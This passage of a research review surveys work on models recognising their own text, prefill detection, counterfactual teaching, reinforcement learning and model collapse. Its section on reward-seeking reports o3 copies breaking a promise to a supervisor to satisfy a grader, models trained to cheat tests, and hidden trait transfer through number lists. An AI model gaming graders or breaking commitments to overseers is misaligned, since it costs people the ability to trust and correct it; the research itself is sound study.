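In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), a study with the UK AI Security Institute, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues measured how often current models can identify inserted text. They wrote 1,527 harmless questions about preferences, such as indie games or blockbusters, and kept those that a model answered the same way across seven wordings. They then inserted text arguing for the opposite choice, either in the model's reasoning, as the first 25 or so words of its answer, or in an earlier assistant turn. After the model had continued, they asked it whether any of its earlier text had come from somebody else.

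When it had to answer without reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were placed, and never denied writing its own text. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on inserted and genuine text, was therefore between 55% and 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. With the strongest prompting that Wang and colleagues tried, it recognised 95% of insertions into its reasoning. Warning models in advance also raised detection, but it made them deny writing more of their own text.

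Wang and colleagues recorded whether the model recognized the insertion and, separately, whether it followed the inserted preference or went back to its usual one. For Claude Opus 4.5, recognizing the insertion and going back to the usual preference often did not happen together.

| Place of the inserted text | Recognised it but followed it | Reverted without recognising it |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
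| Earlier assistant turn | 4% | 28% |
| Reasoning | 11% | 25% |

Reversion is therefore a poor sign that a model has recognised a prefill. Models reverted far more often when the inserted text opposed their usual preference than when it supported it, as one would expect if a model simply prefers indie games. When Wang and colleagues changed the style of the inserted reasoning by having a different model rephrase it, Claude models recognised it much more often but were hardly more likely to revert. The 28% that "followed" a recognised opening also show that a model can identify words as not its own when asked and still build on them, although it may not have recognised them until it was asked.

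On longer transcripts, some of the apparent recognition came from clues that had little to do with authorship:

- Testing software had put hidden formatting tags into messages by GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned these tags as a reason for disowning the messages, and removing them substantially changed the detection rates.
- GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim a programming transcript if the task had succeeded.
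- Claude Opus 4.6 disowned almost every programming transcript, including most of its own successful ones.

Claude Opus 4.5 also denied writing 88% of transcripts in which an assistant had begun to do something harmful. Wang and colleagues had no harmful transcripts that the model had written itself, so they could not measure how often it would wrongly deny writing one. A model trained to behave well might deny writing such text whether or not it wrote it.

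A better-controlled test used 2,772 items from ordinary conversations, in which the researchers either kept an assistant turn or replaced it. Claude Opus 4.6 did best of 14 models. Given one replaced turn and one original, it would rate the replaced one as more suspicious about 80% of the time. But when the researchers just asked models to continue the conversations, only Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever remarked on a replacement, and they rarely did. *Prefill awareness*, an earlier post by Africa, Souly and colleagues from the same team, also described the ability as shallow and seldom spontaneous.

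### Why some tests find almost no recognition

Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, reached a much more negative conclusion. They had each of ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, write 100 short texts and 100 longer ones, then asked every model who had written them. When the models had to pick the author from a list of ten, they were right about 10% to 11% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. On the longer texts, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although these had written only 40% of the texts. When asked only whether they had written a text themselves, the models averaged 82% accuracy on the short texts and 72% on the long ones, below the 90% they would have scored by always answering "no".

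To name the author of a text, a model has to recognise a familiar way of writing and also know its own name and how other models write. In one case, GPT-5 ruled itself out, reasoning that GPT-5 had not been released yet. The entropy measurements don't depend on this knowledge, because they don't involve asking the model a question. Wang and colleagues also gave their models an easier task in one respect, because the inserted text contradicted a preference that the model had expressed seven times.

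St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, tested how much such choices matter, using up to 21 models. Models generally recognized their own text better when they compared two texts than when they judged one, and results varied between summaries, conversations, safety questions and code. Recognition was also better when the texts were in the user's message than in assistant turns, whereas the entropy gap was widest in the assistant's turn. The entropy gap was measured in different models, but this contrast fits the finding by G. and Lindsey that confidence and explicit verdicts rely on separate mechanisms.

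St. Amand and colleagues also found that models tend to claim whichever text seems better as their own. This gives them nearly perfect scores against weaker writers but can push them below chance against stronger ones. Differences in general ability explained about a quarter to a third of the variation in each model's accuracy. When the researchers estimated accuracy against equally able writers, 21 of 23 model set-ups were above chance at comparing two texts in a user's message. For single texts in an assistant turn, the estimates were all within five percentage points of chance. This last result is probably more relevant to whether a model will notice a prefill, because a prefill is also a single text in an assistant turn.

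A model's internal activity can contain more information than its answers, as Laubrock found with German texts. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) fitted probes to the activity of four small models as they read short news summaries. Even without the original prompt, the probes separated each model's own summaries from human ones almost perfectly. Average surprise worked well when the prompt was available but did no better than chance without it. But each model's summaries were compared only with human ones, so the probes may have picked up signs of machine writing in general. The results also don't show that the models use this information when they write.

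### Recognising the Assistant

Even a model that recognises text as its own may be recognising a character. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026), Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote one-sentence summaries of news articles as 22 characters, including a librarian and a pirate. In its default role as the Assistant, the model then judged whether it had written each summary. It gave "Me" a probability of about 0.85 to 0.88 for summaries it had written as the Assistant, 0.89 for the librarian's and 0.05 for the pirate's, although the same weights had produced them all.

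Confidence alone can't explain these answers. The model read famous passages by Shakespeare with very low entropy, because it had memorised them, yet it gave "Me" a probability near zero. Across the 22 characters, though, the more uncertain the Assistant was about a character's text, compared with that character's own reading of it, the less often it claimed the text, with a correlation of −0.81.

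G. also had the model judge authorship while playing each character. The pirate gave "Me" a probability of 0.97 for the dragon's summaries, but the dragon gave it only 0.30 for the pirate's. For distinctive characters like these, the best predictor of the answer was how much more confident the character was than the Assistant would have been on the same text. Comparing the character with the actual writer did not work, and none of the 22 other characters G. tried worked as well as the Assistant as a baseline.

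G. suggests that the model may be carrying out something like a test between two hypotheses,

log q_e(x) − log q_A(x),

where q_e(x) is the probability that the current character would write the text x, and q_A(x) is the probability that the Assistant would. This is the calculation with odds from the start of this section, with the Assistant as the other writer. G. did not test the mechanism directly and calls the idea speculative. All the results also come from one model.

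The earlier measurements by G. and Lindsey suggest that the tie to the Assistant is less strict. When they told all five models to write and read as pirates, each still had its lowest entropy on its own pirate text. In Llama, entropy was low whenever the writing and reading characters matched, and lowest when both were the Assistant. So a model has some signal of its own authorship outside its default role, even if its answers to direct questions depend more on the character.

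In Ortega and colleagues' argument, the model's own words are all those its policy sampled, in any character's voice. The Assistant recognizes a different set of words as its own. In G.'s test, it claimed summaries by Llama's base model about as often as its own, and almost never claimed what it had written as a pirate. If a user ends a role-play and asks the Assistant for advice, a guess the model made as the pirate may then look like information from somebody else.

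## Which training teaches a model that its words are actions?

A model could learn to discount its own guesses, without recognising them as its own, if the corresponding words in its training text were also guesses. In text written by people they often aren't, because the author knew something that the page leaves out. Ortega and colleagues therefore propose counterfactual teaching, a scheme that changes who writes the text a model trains on.

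### An expert who answers after the model has moved

The scheme needs an expert who is present during training and knows the hidden information θ. One episode runs like this:

1. The training program draws θ at random and shows it to the expert but not to the model.
2. The model gives a probability to each action that the expert might take, and the program samples the model's own action, a, from those probabilities.
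3. The expert reveals ā, the action they would have taken at this point. The model pays the log-loss −log P(ā | h), where h is the history so far.
4. The program discards ā and adds a to the history. The environment responds to a, and the episode continues from step 2.

The model also predicts the environment's response o, with a loss of −log P(o | h, a). Ortega and colleagues call this part factual teaching because o really happened, whereas nobody carried out the expert's action ā. For actions, the model is penalized only for giving too little probability to ā, not for the action a that it took.

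In the game with the prize and the frog, the model picks a box at random, so the expert names the same box half the time and the box holds the prize half the time. Both losses are lowest when the model predicts 1/2.

The five-armed bandit shows what happens over more than one move. Among 1,000 episodes that start with a pull of arm 3, we can look at those in which that pull gives no reward.

| | The expert made the first pull | The model made the first pull |
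|---|---|---|
| Episodes that open with arm 3 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Arm 3 is the best arm | 600 | 200 |
| The first pull pays nothing | 450 | 650 |
| Arm 3 is the best arm, among these failures | 150 | 50 |
| The expert's next choice is arm 3, among these failures | 120 (27%) | 90 (14%) |

The model's input is the same in both columns, "arm 3, no reward". Predicting the actual frequency minimises log-loss, so a model trained on the expert's records learns to predict 27%, which is the prediction that follows from conditioning on the first pull. A model trained by counterfactual teaching learns to predict 14%, which follows from treating the first pull as an intervention.

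The general proof works the same way. With P for the model's probabilities and Q for those of the expert and the environment, a training episode has probability

Q(θ) Π_t P(a_t | h_t) Q(ā_t | θ, h_t) Q(o_t | θ, h_t, a_t).

The factor for the model's own action, P(a_t | h_t), doesn't contain θ. Among all the episodes that share a history, it is therefore the same for every θ and cancels, so only the observations count as evidence. The loss on ā_t is then lowest when

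P(a_t | a_1, o_1, …, a_{t−1}, o_{t−1}) = Q(a_t | do(a_1), o_1, …, do(a_{t−1}), o_{t−1}).

The model conditions on its history as any predictor does, without performing an intervention. This gives the right answer because no informed author chose the actions in that history.

The proof assumes that the model is flexible enough to represent the best predictor. It also requires that training not backpropagate gradients through the sampled action, because this could change early actions to make later predictions easier. The model learns only about histories that occur in training.

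In a dialogue, either party might write any given word, so Ortega and colleagues suggest using two different symbols for each token, one for when the model observes it and one for when the model writes it (the "intervened" version). The model has to learn the two separately. With two possible tokens, there are 8 histories of length three, but 64 if each token is also marked with who produced it. Role markers could supply this mark wherever they are accurate.

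### The same procedure for another problem

Robotics researchers already had a similar procedure, DAgger, which *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced. The student acts, and an expert says what to do in the situations the student reaches, to keep small errors from adding up. A learner who drifts toward the kerb needs to know how to steer back, and recordings of a good driver don't show this because the good driver never drifts.

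Ortega and colleagues point out that a student that could already predict the expert perfectly would gain little from this but would still be open to self-delusion. Nearly the same training addresses both problems.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, equate counterfactual teaching with using FORWARD, a predecessor of DAgger, with log-loss. They also tested when self-delusion does harm, using a five-armed bandit in which each pull brings a signal that the arm is right or wrong. They varied how often the signal is false and how often the expert errs. A learner that did not treat its own pulls as evidence matched the expert after 2,000 pulls wherever the signal carried any information. A learner that treated its own pulls as the expert's matched the expert in some settings, but in others it repeated its first arm forever and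 was right one time in five.

A slight change in either error rate could switch the learner from success to failure, probably because even a small imbalance between the weight given to its own pulls and the weight given to the signal adds up over thousands of pulls. Experts who made more mistakes were safer to imitate. On simulated control tasks, learners that trained only on recordings did worse when they could see their own past, while learners that practised in the environment used the same past to work out the hidden facts.

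An informed expert is easy to provide in a simulator, because a program can read the hidden facts directly. Swamy and colleagues mention successes in driving and legged robots, where an expert with full information supervised a learner with less. This is harder to do with text. A doctor who knew the test results would have to read the model's half-finished sentence and give the next word they would write, over and over, even after words the doctor would never have chosen.

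### Why recordings are not enough

Suppose only recordings of the expert exist. In one, the expert opens box 2 and finds the prize, but the model samples box 1 instead. The program can still compute the loss on the expert's choice, but it can't continue the episode because the recording doesn't show what was in box 1.

If the program switched to another recording, one that begins with box 1, it would bring back the correlation between action and hidden fact that the scheme is meant to remove. In that game, the expert opened box 1 because the prize was there. Ortega and colleagues stress that more data wouldn't help, since even a collection with every possible sequence of events has this problem. In 2021 they called the problem open and expected any solution to need assumptions about the hidden information.

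Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, found assumptions that are sufficient. Their example is a driver who has read the weather forecast and slows down for ice that a self-driving car can't see. A car imitating the driver might take its own speed as evidence that there is no ice. Their method estimates how the road responded and what the driver did in each recorded drive. On a new road, the car gives more weight to recordings in which the road responded similarly, and drives as those drivers did. It doesn't use its own actions as evidence about the road.

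They prove that this recovers the right policy from recordings alone if there are infinitely many recordings, each infinitely long, the hidden fact stays fixed throughout, and every combination of situation and action keeps recurring. Their practical method has weaker requirements, but the imitator has to explore the real environment first. The method doesn't need an expert to answer questions, and it did better than ordinary imitation in several control tasks. Web documents are far from meeting the proof's conditions. Most are short, their situations seldom recur, and nobody can go back to the author's circumstances to try something else.

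### Learning from what happens next

A model can also do without the expert if it acts and then trains on what follows. Douglas and colleagues compare what a model learns about the result s of an action a in the two cases, where τ gives the true chance of each result:

from the expert's records: Σ_θ τ(s | a, θ) P(θ) P(a | θ) / P(a),

from its own actions: Σ_θ τ(s | a, θ) P(θ).

In the box game, the upper line gives a prize every time and the lower line gives one half the time. The program needs only a fresh arrangement that doesn't depend on the model's choice and an accurate report of what was in the box, so it can run without information about where the prize is.

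Training a model on its own games corrects its expectations without making it choose better. Douglas and colleagues tested this with their padlock game, in which only the experts know the last five switches. They trained a small transformer on the experts' games, then on games the model had played itself, with failed attempts labelled as failures.

| Training | Delusion measure | Padlocks opened |
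|---|---|---|
| Experts' games | 1.39 | 16.3% |
| Experts' games, then its own | 0.18 | 17.1% |
| Random games only | Not reported | 0.05% |

The measure here compares the model's prediction that the lock is about to open with the true chance, so it measures delusion more directly than the general formula does. A model that was certain the lock would open when the true chance was one in four would score 1.39. Retraining removed most of this false confidence but hardly changed the model's success. The experts' games did help the model open locks, since a model trained without them opened almost none (last row).

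Douglas and colleagues also prove a theorem about getting better. The program samples many games from a policy, keeps those that end in success, trains on them, and repeats. If there is only one move and π_0 is the starting policy, then after k rounds

π_k(a) ∝ π_0(a) P(success | a)^k.

If one action succeeds twice as often as another, its odds relative to the other double each round. For longer games, the proof works backward from the last move, since an early move can be judged properly once the later ones have improved. In the game with diamonds and hearts, the chance of opening with a diamond falls from 1/2 to 1/3, then rises to 1/2, 2/3 and 4/5. In the limit, the policy is optimal and its incoherence is zero. The theorem requires a finite game, exact probabilities, and a starting policy that gives every move a nonzero chance.

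Douglas and colleagues tested this on noughts and crosses with two rounds of retraining on 10,000 games each. The model's play improved. Its average score rose from 0.62 to 0.68 even when it moved second, although it had moved first in every training game. But when it moved first, its measured incoherence fell from 4.48 to 4.05 and then rose to 4.63. Douglas and colleagues note that the theory guarantees a fall only in the limit. Two rounds can't confirm that lower incoherence was the reason for the better play.

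The theorem also assumes that the player sees the whole state of the game. When some information is hidden, keeping only the successes can bring the delusion back. If the program discarded every box game that ended with a frog, the remaining records would again show a prize in whichever box the model opened, as the expert's records did. Sampling a language model's answers and training it on only the correct ones probably has some of this effect, because a lucky guess looks the same as knowledge once the wrong guesses are removed.

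### A context that nobody informed has written

In counterfactual teaching, the model writes the history and the expert supplies the answers. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, show that the history can come from somebody else. Each of their training examples pairs the best action in a task with a record of actions and results from a player who doesn't know the task's hidden facts. A transformer learns to predict the best action from the record. Once trained, the model starts with an empty record and fills it with its own actions.

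On five-armed bandits, this decision-pretrained transformer did as well as two classical statistical methods designed for exploring, though it had never practised exploring. In another test, the model had to find a hidden goal on a 10 × 10 grid, using goals that had not appeared in its training. Given a record of random wandering that had earned about 1 point on average, it earned 61.5.

Lee and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the model carries out Thompson sampling. One condition, which they call compliance, is that each action in the record depends only on what the record already shows. All compliant records lead to the same trained model, whether a random player or a sophisticated algorithm produced them. What matters is therefore whether the writer of the context knew something that the context leaves out, not whether the writer was the model itself.

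They also trained a version on records that included choices by informed experts, which break this condition. On new records, this version was more cautious and behaved like a rule that prefers arms that have been tried often. That preference is sensible when an expert may have chosen the arms, but it would be self-delusion if the model had chosen them itself.

The decision-pretrained transformer needs the best action as a label for every example, although labels from an agent trained by reinforcement learning worked nearly as well. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) places the method in a wider theory, in which one algorithm collects the context and another supplies the action labels. What a model learns generally depends on both algorithms, but what the decision-pretrained transformer learns doesn't depend on the one that collects the context.

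### What supervised fine-tuning covers

Current language models go through none of these schemes in pure form. For supervised fine-tuning, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, write the loss on a request x and a model answer y as

−Σ_t log π(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}).

Loss masking, which leaves the request's tokens out of the training loss, only determines which tokens the model learns to produce. It doesn't teach the model that the answer's tokens are its actions, because the model still predicts each of them from earlier tokens that somebody else chose.

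Suppose an example answer reads, "Your parcel left on Tuesday, so it should arrive tomorrow," and the employee who wrote it had looked up the order. If the transcript includes the search result, the model learns to read the date from it. Otherwise, the model learns to name a day and then rely on it, as the model in the box game does after training on the expert's records. Masking doesn't change this, so the remedy at this stage is to include what the author knew in the text.

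### Preferences and rewards

Preference optimisation compares complete answers. If a judge who knows the details of the order prefers "I can't see your order" to an invented date, training on that comparison makes the invention less likely. But when people or other models wrote both answers, the model gets no feedback on its own guesses, and the pair may not contain a mistake it would make. Developers can instead sample both answers from the model itself, which brings the method much closer to reinforcement learning.

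The evidence from OLMo-3 fits a partial effect. The model's recognition of its own text spread beyond the assistant's turn after preference optimisation, before any reinforcement learning. G. and Lindsey suggest this may be because preference methods reinforce text for being preferred, not for being easy to predict. They leave open whether training on the model's own samples produces a different kind of recognition.

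Reinforcement learning does use the model's own samples. In GRPO, a common method, the model writes a group of answers to the same problem and a program scores them. Each answer then gets an advantage,

A_i = (r_i − average score) / standard deviation of the scores,

and training makes every token in an answer more probable if A_i is positive and less probable if it is negative. If two of eight answers are right, each right one gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing.

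In this kind of training, the history contains the model's own guesses and the score depends on the facts, so building on guesses is rewarded only to the extent that they are accurate. But the result also depends on how the scoring treats uncertainty. Suppose the model picks a closed box that has an even chance of holding a prize, and must then either announce that the prize is there or admit that it doesn't know. A correct announcement earns 1 and a false one earns 0, so announcing earns 0.5 on average. With the same experience of boxes, a model will learn to admit its ignorance if doing so earns 0.6, and to announce a prize if admitting ignorance earns nothing.

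GRPO's loss covers only the model's own tokens, so it teaches the model which words earn reward but doesn't teach it facts. The model need not learn to predict the environment's replies. It could stop acting on its guesses and still write that the box contains a prize if someone asked it to continue the transcript.

| Method | Who wrote the earlier words of the answer | What the training signal depends on |
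|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Usually another author | That author's next word |
| Preference optimisation on collected answers | Other authors | Which whole answer a judge prefers |
| Reinforcement learning | The model | The score of the whole answer |
| Counterfactual teaching | The model | What an informed expert would do next |

### A teacher that has seen the solution

The closest current relative of counterfactual teaching in language models is on-policy self-distillation. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, use one model as both student and teacher. The student sees a problem, such as finding the derivative of 3x² + 2x − 5 at x = 2, and writes an answer. The teacher is the same model with a worked solution in its prompt. It reads the student's answer and gives its own probabilities for each next token, and training moves the student's probabilities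 toward these:

Σ_n D( p_T(· | x, y*, ŷ_{<n}) ‖ p_S(· | x, ŷ_{<n}) ).

Here ŷ_{<n} is what the student has written so far, y* is the solution, and D measures how far apart the two distributions are. As in counterfactual teaching, the student writes the history and an informed teacher provides the target for what comes next. On competition mathematics, Zhao and colleagues report matching GRPO's results with far fewer generated tokens.

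Later studies were less favourable. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, found that when a model had already seen the solutions to 100 problems, its answers shrank from about 13,000 tokens to 1,900, and words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" fell from 183 per answer to 9. They then fine-tuned a model either on 800 correct answers written without seeing the solution or on 800 written after seeing it. Its score on a mathematics competition fell from 54.8 to 51.0 with the first set and to 20.2 with the second.

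The fine-tuned model had learned to write as if it knew the answer. Training a student model on its own answers reduces this mismatch but doesn't remove it. When Kim and colleagues did this with a fully informed teacher, the student's score still fell by about 40%, while GRPO raised it slightly.

Counterfactual teaching doesn't teach a model to seek information that the expert already has. A doctor who has seen the test results doesn't order the test again. A model that learns from this doctor may correctly remain unsure after its own guess, but it never learns to ask for the test. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to ask and check if doing so improves its score.

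Adhinarta and colleagues doubt that self-distillation transfers much knowledge. An earlier test of a related method used the same programming problems for training and evaluation. When Adhinarta and colleagues used separate problems for each, GRPO improved three models by 2.6 to 4.9 points on new problems, while the related method lowered their scores by 0.5 to 9.9 points. They also found that giving the teacher the solution in Zhao and colleagues' method barely changed its predictions. Most of the gain came from teaching a model in its quick mode to write as it does in its reasoning mode. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) likewise warns that information specific to one problem may not transfer to a student that lacks it.

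These results concern accuracy in mathematics, science and programming, where the problem usually contains everything needed to answer it. They don't show how the method would handle facts that a student can't work out.

### What else a reward teaches

When a model learns from scores, one effect of its words is the score they receive. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked whether models come to aim for that score. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A model that tries to please its grader and one that tries to follow its developers' intentions behave alike when the grader rewards what the developers intend, so the researchers made the two conflict.

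The experiment fine-tuned pairs of copies of OpenAI's o3 on thousands of invented documents. The copies were saved at four points of a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. One model in each pair read that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other read the reverse. The documents described what each party wants but not how any model behaves, so the models had no described behavior to imitate. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, which it needed to finish the task.

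| Copy of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

A similar trend appeared for harmless matters of programming style, averaged over 14 tests. The grader's influence grew during the run, whether the opposing party was the users, the leadership or an invented European law, while the balance between the other parties changed much less. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests and uncertain on the other two. The method also identified models that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. For gpt-oss-120b, the average shift toward the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points, and for Kimi K2.5 from 2 to 15.

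On the promise test, the late copy's behaviour depends more than the early copy's on what it believes its actions will cause, although the researchers changed those beliefs by changing its weights. The late copy therefore comes closer to Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent, and in this sense reinforcement learning can teach a model that its words are actions.

A model can learn that its words are actions without learning that they aren't evidence. It may choose every sentence for its effect on a grader and still treat the sentence as true once it is in the transcript. The two lessons can even conflict. If a grader can't check a hidden fact and scores confident answers higher, a reward-seeking model can get a higher score by stating its guess as knowledge.

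### The missing test

In 2024, Douglas and colleagues proposed studying full-scale language models next, and asked how training on human preferences would change the effects they had found in small games. As of December 2026, no one seems to have published an experiment that directly measures self-delusion before and after each stage of a large model's training.

Indirect evidence suggests that reinforcement learning has only partly taught models that their words are actions. Models that reason before answering ignored their earlier mistakes in the running-sum task, but such models still relied on premature guesses about what users wanted. Training on self-contained problems in mathematics and programming may explain both results, because it rewards a model for redoing a calculation but rarely leads it to guess a fact that only someone else knows.

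A researcher could test this directly with the copies of OLMo-3 from each training stage. The test would ask each copy which of two closed boxes holds a coin, then measure its confidence in the named box in two cases, one where the copy guesses and one where a user who has looked inside gives the answer. A copy that treats its words as actions should stay at 50% after its own guess and rise well above that after the user's answer.

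## What can a model learn from text written by earlier machines?

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to continue text that another author wrote, and by 2026 that author is often another language model. The web text that developers collect for pre-training also contains a growing share of text from language models. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of web pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited, based on a sample of more than five million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The share has grown by about eight percentage points a year since early 2025. It was 11.6% on the most central sites, such as those of large institutions, and 27.5% on the least connected ones.

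Other estimates differ. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in the Pew Research Center essay *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found significant signs of AI authorship in 10% of English-language pages in July 2026, and in over a third of those published since the release of ChatGPT. They counted the pages that one detector flagged, while Visokay and colleagues, who also found more machine text in English than in other languages, combined two detectors and corrected for their errors. The gap therefore probably comes from the methods. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports an estimate by the company Graphite that about half of new English-language articles are AI-written, with little change since early 2025.

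Text written by a machine can be evidence about the world it describes, the machine that wrote it, and how a model reading it should behave. Training a model only to predict such text does not specifically teach it to distinguish these three kinds of evidence.

### Guesses among the experts' records

Suppose that the records of the box game no longer come only from experts who know where the prize is. A share m of them comes from machines that pick a box at random, and nothing in a record shows who made it. Experts and machines both pick box 1 half the time, so the choice gives no clue to its author either. A reader who sees that somebody chose box 1 should therefore calculate

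P(prize in box 1 | recorded choice is box 1) = (1 − m) × 1 + m × 1/2 = 1 − m/2.

If m is 0.4, the reader should believe a recorded choice with probability 80%.

Real machines do better than chance on most subjects. If they are right with probability r, the result is 1 − m(1 − r), or 96% when r is 0.9. A machine's accuracy also depends on what it had in its context. If it wrote a page about local buses with the timetable in its context, the page may be nearly as reliable as the timetable.

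Agreement between records helps only if they are independent. If two authors from the original mixture separately choose the same box in the same game, the probability that they are right rises from 80% to 94%. If the second record is a copy of the first, it stays at 80%. A thousand pages by one popular model are closer to copies than a thousand pages by different people, because a model tends to repeat its own mistakes.

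Now suppose the machines also write down a result. They learned the game from experts' records, in which the opened box always holds the prize, so they write "opened box 1, found the prize" without opening anything. Every record in the collection then includes "found the prize", although one in five is false. A model that learns from the collection will predict a prize with certainty, and its own records will include the same phrase. The text looks exactly the same as m approaches one, even though the share of true records falls to a half.

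Ortega and colleagues argue that if a model's output ends up in the web text it later learns from, relearning will only confirm the model's biases, "that is, its delusions".

Ordinary errors are easier to correct. Suppose a model picks box 1 in 60% of the games it writes, while the experts pick it in 50%. Retraining the model only on its own output leaves the figure at 60%, because the model relearns its own frequencies. If 40% of the training text is the model's own and the rest comes from experts, the figure falls to 54% after one round of retraining, 51.6% after the next, and continues toward 50%. The experts' records correct this error because they show a different frequency from the model's. But the opened box always holds the prize in those records too, so they can't correct the model's belief that it always does. Correcting that belief would take records by uninformed players who really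 opened the boxes and reported the frogs.

### Losing the rare cases

These calculations assume an unlimited supply of text. When the supply is limited, chance adds new errors each time one model learns from another. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) calls the resulting decline model collapse. At first the models lose information about rare events. Later, their output barely resembles the original data and often varies much less.

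Suppose one document in a thousand mentions a rare disease, and each model learns from 1,000 documents written by the model before it. There is a 37% chance that none of the 1,000 mentions the disease. A model that copies the frequencies perfectly will then give the disease a probability of zero, and no later model will mention it. Shumailov and colleagues show that if this continues for long enough, only one kind of document remains.

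They also tested a small language model. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement for the whole data set, fine-tuned the next model on the replacement, and repeated this several times. They measured each model's perplexity on real text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. When they kept none of the original articles, perplexity rose from about 20 to 28. When they kept a random 10% of them, performance fell only slightly. The later models mostly wrote text to which the first model assigned high probability, but they also wrote some that it would never have produced.

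New web pages add to the old web rather than replacing it, so *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared replacing old training data with adding to it. The researchers trained series of small models on simple children's stories, and in each round the latest model wrote as many new stories as there had been at the start. The models became steadily worse at predicting stories from the original collection when the new stories replaced the old ones, but when the new stories were added to the old ones, later models did as well as the first or better. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the text from outside the loop that protected the later models didn't have to be written by people.

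For a model that fits a straight line, replacing the data in each round adds about the same amount of squared error each time, so the total grows without limit. If the data accumulate instead, the data from round i make up only about 1/i of the collection, and the error they add shrinks as 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, so the total error stays bounded however many rounds there are. If each round uses a larger amount of purely synthetic data, the added error shrinks only as 1/i, and the total still grows without limit, though slowly.

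Accumulation doesn't always work this well. In a test with pictures of faces, Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that the error still rose slowly and details such as glasses disappeared. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard statistical assumptions, accumulation can prevent collapse even as the share of real data approaches zero. It also constructs artificial cases that break these assumptions, in which collapse happens arbitrarily fast. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a result by Dohmatob and colleagues in which collapse persists even when real and synthetic data are mixed.

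Researchers disagree partly because they define model collapse differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. In one image experiment, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited it as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that developers can readily avoid the most catastrophic forms of collapse, but that the loss of rare material is a real threat.

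All of this work tests whether later models still match the original data. Such a test can't detect the delusion in the box game, because a model that always predicts a prize matches the experts' records perfectly.

### What a checker adds

Yi, Liu and colleagues point out in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) that developers rarely use machine text without filtering it first. In the box game, a checker who has looked inside the boxes could remove every wrong guess from a hundred random records, leaving about fifty true ones. The machines had no information about the prize, so all the information about it in the remaining records comes from the checker. A checker who judged only whether a record looked like an expert's would let every record through and add no information.

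Yi and colleagues trained a program to generate pictures of handwritten digits, starting with 500 real pictures. They then repeatedly retrained it on the tenth of its own output that a checker rated most realistic. After 40 rounds, the best version scored 21.2 on a measure of distance from real pictures, compared with 17.6 for a program trained on all 60,000 real pictures. The strongest checker had also seen all 60,000, so its ratings gave the program some information from those pictures. Checkers that had seen fewer pictures helped less, and some eventually made the program worse. A small language model tested on news summaries improved and then levelled off when a filter kept only the summaries closest to human ones, but hardly changed without the filter.

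Yi and colleagues prove that, for the straight-line model, repeated filtering pulls the model's estimate toward the checker's. Suppose that a coin lands heads 50% of the time, the model's estimate starts at 30%, the checker's is 60%, and each round moves the model's estimate halfway to the checker's. The model's estimate rises to 45%, 52.5%, 56.3% and then 58.1%. Its error falls from 20 points to 2.5 in two rounds, then grows.

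Keeping only true answers makes machine text better evidence about the world, but it can make the text a worse guide to how to behave, because the remaining answers include lucky guesses that look like knowledge.

### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

Machine text can also reveal something about the model that wrote it, even when no human reader would notice. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the experiment and repeated it as follows:

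1. They told a "teacher" model that it loves a certain animal, such as wolves, and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discarded every answer that contained anything other than correctly formatted numbers.
3. They fine-tuned a "student", the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
4. They asked the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

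A small Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before this training and in up to 50.4% afterwards. The training had no effect for some animals, such as dolphins.

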